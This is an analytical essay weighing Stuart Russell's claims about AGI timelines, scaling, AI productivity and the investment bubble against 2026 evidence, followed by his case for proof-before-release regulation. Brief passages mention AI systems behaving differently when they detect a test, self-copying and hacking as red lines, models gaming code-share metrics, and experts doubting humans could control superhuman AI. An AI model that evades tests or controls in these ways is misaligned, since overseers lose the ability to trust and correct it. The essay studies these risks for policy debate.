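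Including the unreleased models makes a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for released models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work, because most of the tests have clear answers.

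METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors like fast progress, but Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, so the company had conflicting interests.

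A factor of two may sound modest for a technology that writes most of the code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast as before.
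2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the pace grows with the square root of the amount of work. Researchers must therefore get through four to nine times as much.
3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the easy ones now run out sooner. This raises her estimate to about ten times as much work.

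Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm her figure, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount. If a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half on work that AI cannot speed up, instant coding would at most double the output. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled a similar bottleneck, in which a company can test many more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

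OpenAI has reported something similar about its own models. On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that Astra is the first model with this rating to go to outside customers. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, "High" meant a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is far short of replacing the researchers. The next level, "Critical", was for fully automated research or a sustained fivefold speed-up.

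### The dates people give

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because people are often predicting different events. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

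Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He suggests an "Einstein Test", which few physicists would have passed, in which a system that knows only the physics of 1911 has to derive general relativity. His fellow co-founder Shane Legg predicts "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can, and has long put the chance of it by 2028 at about 50%.

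*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the *AI 2027* team's current forecasts for two events. The first is the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. The second is the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be better than top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. All of the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

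METR's study was their main reason for bringing the dates forward. If AI caused 80% of a 90% increase in the pace of progress, AI alone has raised that pace to about 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in the original scenario. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 once they required it to match the speed-up of 1.7. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, and they have not worked out why it was wrong. It is fair to take this error as a sign that progress is faster than they thought, but it is also a reason not to put much weight on the model's new dates.

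Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, considers a more extreme outcome. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he was thinking of systems much better than humans at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of controlling them. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who debated Kokotajlo on the same podcast, is more doubtful that AI will accelerate AI research.

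| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | AGI, undefined | Already here in September 2026 | AGI Society |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years, so by 2028 or 2029 | Kanchwala |
| *AI 2027* authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| *AI 2027* authors | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
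| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three by November 2027 | Patel |
| Erdil | Runaway improvement in AI software | 10–20% within three years | Patel |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of AGI. Someone could agree with Huang that AGI has arrived in some loose sense and still expect full automation in 2040. Russell's AGI must match people in every relevant dimension, so a Superhuman AI Researcher that could design neural networks but could not quickly learn an unfamiliar job might not qualify.

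But different definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. Patel reports that Erdil put the odds of rapid self-improvement producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put the odds of the same event at more than 50%. The dates are further apart than those odds suggest. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows the individual *AI 2027* authors expecting AI to beat top experts between September 2027 and September 2028, about 12 years before Erdil's median for full automation. Full automation may include physical work, which would explain part of the gap, but much of the rest is probably real disagreement about what happens once AI does AI research. Even people who follow the evidence closely disagree on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less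 likely than not.

### Months or decades

Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is over the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI researchers could keep making AI more efficient with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Each improvement would help them find the next, until they had made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not to happen within three years, but Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for that much confidence.

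Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If it takes three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long to arrive, and progress slows. A fixed stock of chips makes acceleration harder. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the researchers' work without more computing power for experiments raises the pace by only 41%, although better software may also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

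The loop would also have to produce the kind of idea Russell has in mind. Automated search works best when a computer can check the result quickly. Much AI research allows this, because a researcher can train a small model with a proposed change and see whether its score improves. But a new way for machines to build up knowledge over years might show no advantage in a short test on a small model. Finding it would depend more on what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Lifland and colleagues extend a trend in this ability too, and in their full model the typical AI of September 2026 already matched a median researcher. If they are right, AI may soon be better than people at choosing experiments.

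Russell has never said how long the missing breakthroughs would take to find, and his story about Szilard allows for a very short wait. Suppose human researchers working at their old pace would need 20 years. If METR's factor of two applied to breakthroughs as well as to test scores, the wait would fall to ten years. For it to fall below one year, research would have to run more than 20 times as fast as before, and nobody has yet measured a speed-up that large.

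## What the results of 2026 show about Russell's predictions

Russell's forecast has no date, so nothing that happened in 2026 could prove it wrong. But he supported it with claims about the present, which events can test. In February he said that scaling had run into diminishing returns, that programmers' gains from AI "might be illusory", and that the technology could not earn back what investors were putting into it. Evidence from the ten months since then counts against his remarks on diminishing returns and programming. It is too early to say whether he was right that investors would not recover their money.

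### Diminishing returns

By one measure, scaling has always had diminishing returns. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes and found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 11%. Each further cut of that size therefore takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

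Abilities can improve much faster than loss, because a slightly lower error rate at each step can make a long task feasible. Russell was complaining about what the money buys, so measures of ability are a fairer test of his complaint than loss is. *FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) introduced unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) collected expert-level questions from many academic fields. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as architectural plans and video games. Evaluators judged whether the result was at least as good as the professional's. The latest scores on the exam and the freelance projects come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

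| Test | Best early score | Best score in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Under 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September) | Glazer and colleagues; Todd |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November) | Phan and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November) | Mazeika and colleagues; Anthropic |

Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam are not fully comparable, because the model in November could use tools and the models in the original paper could not. The freelance score also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released only a little earlier, scored about 21%. Still, none of the three results suggests that the current method is nearing its limits.

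In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. A high test score can result from training a model for the test or from test questions leaking into its training data, but neither explains a proof that nobody had found before. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Its best-known consequence is a limit on the error in a standard formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number. For one trillion, the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes. The first computer-checked version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

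On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Linear operators are rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. A rotation of ordinary space is one example, and it leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator on Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, likewise maps some smaller space within it into itself. Per Enflo built operators without this property on other infinite-dimensional spaces decades ago, and Claude's paper constructs the first on Hilbert space.

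### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that are each true or false. A formula lists conditions with up to three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver must find values that satisfy every condition or show that none exist. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Before 2026 the best algorithms needed roughly 1.307ⁿ steps for *n* variables, which is only 4 × 10¹¹ for 100. But the work still doubled with every 2.6 additional variables, so 1,000 variables could require more than 10¹¹⁶ steps.

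The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around the turn of the century, was that no algorithm could avoid this pattern. A better method might double its work only with every 50 extra variables, or every 5,000, but no method could raise that number above some fixed limit. Computer scientists relied on this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

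Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that on 16 October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that escapes the pattern. With this algorithm, the number of added variables it takes to double the work grows without limit as formulas get longer. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI released its own refutation with a computer-checked proof on 26 October, and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The result leaves open whether 3-SAT has a truly fast algorithm, which is the question of whether P equals NP. It concerns how the work grows for very long formulas, so it does not by itself speed up any software in use today.

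This result is awkward for Russell's argument that the field trains circuits when it needs programs. A trained network, reasoning in text, produced a new program, along with a proof that it works on formulas of any length. The Go system KataGo, by contrast, seems to have learned a rule that worked only on familiar shapes, and had no way to write the rule down and check it. According to Stellar Moments, Russell also told Suri that scientific progress was happening "separate from the public-facing large language models", with the protein-folding system AlphaFold as his main example. AlphaFold has knowledge of physics and chemistry built in. But the mathematical results of 2026 came from general-purpose language models, although the companies had not released some of them.

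Mathematics suits these models unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people also still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies in most of this work. In the ten days in November that the article covers, AI also helped produce a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory. Lean can check the framework's mathematics, but only experiments can test whether it describes nature. In the same ten days, a 16-year-old solved several conjectures in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop, so the human contribution no longer has to come from a professional.

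### Software productivity

Russell's remark about programmers closely matches a well-known experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most an hour or two long, and the team randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

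Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions and spent some of their time cleaning up the ones they accepted. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little.

The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but Russell was applying it to tools a year newer. METR published its next results on 24 February, less than three weeks after the podcast, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). It had started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits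 were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR did not trust these numbers, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder. It concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that it could not measure by how much.

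Russell's point about the cost of fixing bad code has held up better. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may be lower now, but code that passes its tests can still need more work from other people.

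METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes it hard to argue that the gains inside the leading companies are an illusion. The estimate is better evidence than the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, because a model can raise its share by writing needlessly long programs without getting more done. But software is only part of the work at these companies, and Wiblin notes that coding takes up less and less of their employees' time as AI takes it over.

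Russell's description was a fair account of the tools of early 2025, but it was out of date by the time he gave it. He had been more careful in his Munich interview in January, where he reported the same findings but said he expected some productivity gains. It is still unclear how large the gains are for an ordinary company with old, untidy software.

### The bubble

In Munich, Russell gave a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come in time, which left a 75% chance that the investment bubble would burst first. He thought revenue and profits from AI at its current level of ability were too small to justify the spending. He did not think the breakthroughs would be good news, because the world would then have AGI and no way to control it.

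These odds add up to 100% only if Russell rules out two other outcomes. AI companies could earn enough by improving existing methods, without a breakthrough or a crash. Or the breakthroughs could come and investors could lose their money anyway, as happened when British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s even though the railways were a great success.

Russell puts the AI industry's investment at $3 trillion over three years. If the buildings and equipment last five years on average, their owners must earn roughly $600 billion a year to recover the cost, before they pay for electricity and staff or make any profit. Wiblin reaches the same figure from the industry's capital spending for 2026, which he puts at about $600 billion. He thinks the new data centres must bring in about that much revenue each year, because chips wear out or become obsolete.

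Revenue is still well below that, but it has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12, reached $47 billion in May. By Todd's count, Anthropic and OpenAI together passed $100 billion in July, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year. Wiblin thought they were on course for more than $200 billion by then. If revenue only doubled each year after that, it would pass $600 billion in about 19 months. In the first half of 2026 it was growing fast enough to multiply by eight in a year. Russell's statement in February that the industry was "nowhere close" to a substantial return, reported in *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, was reasonable at the time but is less so now.

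But this comparison overstates the position of data-centre owners, because they receive only part of what AI companies earn. Wiblin reports that the gross margin on running AI models rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May. Computing therefore takes less than 30 cents of each dollar customers pay for answers. The AI companies also rent computing power for research and training, but much of the money for that has come from investors, who could stop providing it.

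Prices are a more direct sign of whether the industry has built too much. The cost of a given amount of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50%. Demand was growing faster than companies could install newer chips.

Spending has grown too. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, and Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans that total about $740 billion for 2026. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, although this includes leases of up to 30 years. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses generate.

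The companies are borrowing to cover the difference, which worries the Bank of England. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds this year. In November the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Sales then rise without any new customer from outside the industry. Debt makes disappointing results more dangerous because a company must repay it on schedule even if revenue arrives late. The Bank also said share prices looked "stretched" and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. This supports Russell's view that a crash is a serious risk, though the Bank did not say one was likely.

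As of early December, the bubble, if it is one, has not burst. Share prices fell sharply in November after Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Mowshowitz reports that President Trump intervened to have him reinstated. A scare over Nvidia's leadership is different from a discovery that its customers cannot make money from AI. Anthropic went ahead with its plan to go public in November, according to *AI #195* (2026), an earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter.

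Russell based his 75% figure on what "the technology we have now" could earn, and the technology has since improved. If it improved without a breakthrough, investors may not need one to get their money back.

### Scale or new ideas

Until 2023 most of the improvement in language models came from scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and attributed 60–95% of recent gains to growth in computing power. It also found that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

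Reasoning models make it harder to separate the contribution of scale from that of new ideas. Training by reward is decades old, but applying it on a large scale to language models, using problems with checkable answers, was new. Wiblin attributes the coding agents of late 2025 to both scale and this training. Programming provides a lot of feedback, which Wiblin says is the best predictor of how fast AI improves in a field.

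Wiblin also concludes that letting models use more computing power on each question contributed less than people had believed. Russell describes reasoning models as a way to spend more computing power on exploring more lines of thought. But if Wiblin is right, training has also made the models better at each step.

Some gains need neither scale nor a new theory. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human. This is some of the best evidence against Russell's view that AI needs billions of examples where people need a handful, although working out a small artificial world is much easier than learning a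 profession.

The gains of 2026 came from scale, new training methods and ordinary engineering. Outsiders cannot measure how much each contributed because AI companies publish so little. If reasoning models are only another kind of scaling, as Russell maintains, then scaling has achieved far more than he expected.

The tasks that models still fail tend to be ones that a computer can't score quickly. Fable 5.2 failed on 59% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Researchers have put AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin reports that models still struggle to run a business, and he considers the gap in performance between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Mowshowitz finds the models "remarkably bad" at writing.

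Russell could fairly point out that running a shop takes long-term planning and cumulative learning, which he has listed since 2019 as missing from AI. For example, a manager who discovers in March that a supplier is unreliable has to remember it in June. But the freelance projects are messy too, and the best score on them rose sixteenfold in 13 months. Current AI has a real weakness here, but nobody knows whether it is permanent.

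### Whether Russell has changed his mind

Russell does not appear to have revised his estimate in public since February. In May, as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that a "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to ABC News. In June he told the German magazine Der Spiegel that adequate safeguards might take up to a decade to develop and that the world needed a moratorium in the meantime, according to osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*. In October he discussed whether alignment was possible at all. In his reported remarks on these occasions, he talked about danger and control and gave no new odds for AGI.

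Some other experts have openly changed their forecasts. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Russell's position in January was also less sceptical than his February headline suggests. He did not say when he expected the bubble to burst, but his investment figure covers the years up to 2028. If he had roughly that period in mind, he gave a one-in-four chance that the missing ideas would arrive within three years. Erdil gave slightly lower odds that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts are about different things, but Russell's suggests that someone can expect several more breakthroughs and still think AGI might be close.

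### What would settle the matter

To test Russell's claim that AGI needs several more breakthroughs, he and his critics would have to agree in advance on what counts as one. He declined to say what the new ideas might be when the Munich interviewer asked him. Without a list, his supporters can count any future success as a breakthrough, even if his critics consider it engineering.

Outsiders could work out how much of the progress came from scale and how much from new ideas if companies disclosed how their models' perplexity had improved over time and how much computing power they used, both for initial training and for training by reward. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. In November OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity over time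 and asked other companies to do the same, according to Mowshowitz.

A test of cumulative learning would take longer. Researchers could give an AI system and a capable person the same unfamiliar job for six months and count their mistakes each week. The AI would probably make fewer mistakes at first. If the person kept improving while the AI levelled off, with its notes growing longer and less useful, that would be good evidence for Russell's view that something is missing. If AI systems built with current methods kept pace with people in a wide range of jobs, it would be hard to identify what further breakthroughs would add.

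A test based on the Go experiment would take fewer resources. Researchers could explain the ring attack in words to a reasoning agent, let it write a program to track which stones are in danger, and then have it play against an attacker trained to beat it. If the agent withstood the attacker, the result would weaken Russell's best experimental evidence, at least for systems that can reason and write code.

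A long stall in AI abilities while computing power continued to grow would be much better evidence for Russell's claim that AGI needs more breakthroughs than a stock market crash would be. There was no sign of such a stall in 2026. A crash would not settle the question, because prices could collapse after companies had borrowed too much, even while their models kept improving.

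## Russell's case for proof before release

When nobody knows whether an AI system is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has to prove it. If a government must prove danger before it can block a release, a company can sell a system that nobody understands. If the company must prove safety, it has to wait. Russell wants the company to carry this burden. The reasons he has given since 2023 amount to the following argument:

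1. Some of the harm that AI could do is irreversible, so a penalty afterwards would come too late.
2. The developer knows more about the system than anyone else and gains the most from selling it, while much of the risk falls on other people.
3. Companies in other dangerous industries must show that their products are safe before they sell them.
4. If AI companies cannot do the same, the reason is the technology they chose, and that choice does not entitle them to an exemption.

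Therefore a developer should have to show that an AI system meets stated safety limits before releasing it, and should not release it otherwise.

Russell presented much of this case to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, gave four examples of successful regulation, "nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, and sandwiches". Food safety experts had told him that there are far more rules for sandwiches than for AI. He wrote that in each case the provider has to show that the product meets specified criteria before selling it, and "if that's not possible, so be it."

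The argument is stronger for harms that can't be undone. A company whose chatbot defames someone can pay compensation and correct the record, so a court can deal with it afterwards. But nobody can undo an engineered epidemic or call back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The claim that developers know more about their models than regulators do also needs qualifying, because Russell says that even developers don't understand how their language models work internally. Still, developers have the training data, the test results and the early versions of the model, and a regulator starts with none of these. Users are in a worse position still. OpenAI had advised them to avoid high-stakes uses, and Russell objected that many users have little interest in preventing risks to others.

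### Red lines

Russell does not expect developers to prove that a system is safe in general. He told the Senate that nobody could yet write a rule forbidding exactly those systems that threaten human existence. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* a year later, he said that "safe" was too general to define and depended on context and culture. For example, the same answer about drug doses might help a nurse but endanger a teenager.

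His red lines are behaviours that developers would have to rule out. They are meant to avoid this problem by covering only conduct that almost everyone would call unacceptable. Ideally, the definitions would be clear enough for a computer to detect violations. The red lines should also be easy to defend in public, because he expects companies to lobby hard against them. His examples have varied over the years, and most are harder to define than they look.

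| Red line | When Russell proposed it | A difficulty in defining it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself without permission | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Agents copy software for ordinary reasons, such as making backups |
| Breaking into other computers | 2023, 2024 | Companies pay testers to break into their own systems |
| Helping people build biological weapons | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Vaccine researchers need some of the same information |
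| Defaming real people | 2023 | The truth of a statement may be in dispute |
| Revealing secret information | 2023 | The developer may not know what is secret |
| Posing as a human | 2026 | Users may ask a chatbot to play a character |

Advice about weapons and computer security raises a further problem. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that publicly advises a defender and an attacker, both with less information or computing power than the AI. They proved that public advice which helps the defender involves a fundamental trade-off. A strict rule against helping attackers would therefore also hurt defenders, such as programmers who need to know about a flaw to fix it. A company might reduce this harm by checking who its users are and giving some answers only in private.

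Russell also wants a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch, in case a proof turns out to be wrong. Providers would have to withdraw any system that broke the rules, and FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023) reported that he supported forced recalls. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, extended the idea to open-source systems, where every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

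Russell calls these rules necessary but not sufficient for safety. A system could obey every rule in the table and still manipulate millions of voters. He expects the rules to help indirectly, because a developer who can prove that a system will never copy itself must have learned a lot about predicting and controlling it. But in his Munich interview in January 2026, he said that rules are effective only if compliance necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. His own red lines do not meet that standard for the risk of extinction, because they cover only the dangers somebody has thought to list.

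### How much risk to accept

On 29 January 2026, Russell took questions at an online meeting of IASEAI, the association he heads. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he gave examples of the risk levels he wants governments to set. He said an AI impersonating a human once a month might be acceptable, but the limit for human extinction should be perhaps a "one in 100 million chance per year".

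The amount of testing needed depends on whether the monthly limit applies to the whole service or to each user. Suppose a chatbot service handles a billion conversations a day. If the limit applies to the whole service, it allows one failure in 30 billion conversations, and a developer would need about 90 billion test conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its chatbot meets this limit. If it applies to each user, and a user has ten conversations a day, 900 test conversations without a failure would be enough.

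With about eight billion people alive, the limit for extinction is equivalent to an average of 80 deaths a year, so it is less strict than it sounds. That figure excludes people who would otherwise have been born later. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each AI system or to all of them together. If 1,000 systems each exactly met the limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be one in 100,000 a year.

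Russell contrasts such limits with the risks that company leaders admit to. In Munich he said the AI companies themselves put the chance of extinction at 10%, 20% or 25%, and in some cases 50%, if they reach their goal of AGI. These are total probabilities, while Russell's limit of one in 100 million is an annual rate, so it is misleading to say that 10% is ten million times his limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or a million times the limit. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times the limit. However, the leaders' figures are opinions, and nobody has derived them from a tested model of how extinction would happen.

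An annual limit on risk also suits AGI less well than it suits a power station, which runs for decades at roughly the same risk. Most of the danger from AGI might come in the first few years, in which case a limit on total risk would be more useful.

No developer could show by testing alone that a system met the extinction limit, since that would take about 300 million years of operation without a disaster. Nuclear regulators estimate the risk of rare accidents by calculating how failures of individual parts could combine. Stellar Moments reports that this kind of assessment is still impossible for language models, because nobody understands how they work. It adds that malicious users, unlike earthquakes, deliberately target weaknesses. No powerful language model could therefore be shown to meet the limit today. In his Munich interview, which appeared on the day of the IASEAI meeting, Russell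 was stricter and said that the acceptable risk of extinction was presumably zero. No evidence could ever show that a system met that limit.

### The airline that bred giant birds

In his 2024 talk, Russell told an alternative history of aviation in which breeding ever larger birds overtook the Wright brothers' technology soon after their first flight. Once the wingspans reached 150 or 200 feet, the birds could carry passengers, and they attracted most of the investment. The breeders asked the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to certify a bird for passengers. The FAA replied that in all the tests the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and told the breeders to come back when they could prove that accidents would be very rare. Instead, the breeders lobbied Congress and got rid of the rules. When Russell retold the story in January 2026, the breeding companies also said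 they did not know how the birds worked and disclaimed liability.

He tells it in reply to AI companies, which he says repeatedly argue that they cannot make any confident statement about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring one would stop their work and China would take over the world. Russell answers that the companies created this difficulty by choosing a technology about which nobody can make such statements. He told the IASEAI meeting that training a giant black box might not be a feasible way to build AI if it cannot support the guarantees people need. He also considers the argument about China misplaced, because China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world".

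The story combines two complaints, that the birds eat people and that nobody knows how they work. A regulator could reject them for the first reason alone. If one breed had flown ten million times without hurting anyone, the FAA might reasonably certify it without understanding its brain. Drug regulators can similarly approve a medicine that has done well in trials, even if nobody knows exactly how it works.

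But good test results are weaker evidence for an AI system than for a medicine. Unlike a medicine, an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test, and some users work hard to get around its safeguards, while patients do not usually try to make a medicine fail. These differences are a better reason than the bird story for also wanting to understand the system.

### Liability, insurance and chips

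At the IASEAI meeting Russell also argued for making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Software companies have long avoided this through their licence terms, and he cited a Microsoft licence that limits the company's liability to $5. If AI companies were truly liable, they would need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures before covering them. He cited domestic electricity as a precedent, which caused frequent fires and electrocutions early on. Insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify products, and Russell thinks people would have adopted electricity much more slowly without it.

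Stellar Moments points out that liability changes a company's incentives without requiring regulators to understand the technology in depth. But liability works worst for the harms Russell fears most, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no one would be left to sue after human extinction. Courts could reasonably replace regulators for defamation, but not for an engineered pandemic.

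Neither laws nor lawsuits will stop a criminal who runs a model in secret. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Russell therefore wants chips that run only software that comes with evidence of its safety. In his 2023 testimony he suggested that chips first check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Later, each program would carry a mathematical proof, which the chip could check quickly by itself, a technique known as proof-carrying code. Developers would also write new software to run only on chips that make the check, which would give everyone a reason to switch to them.

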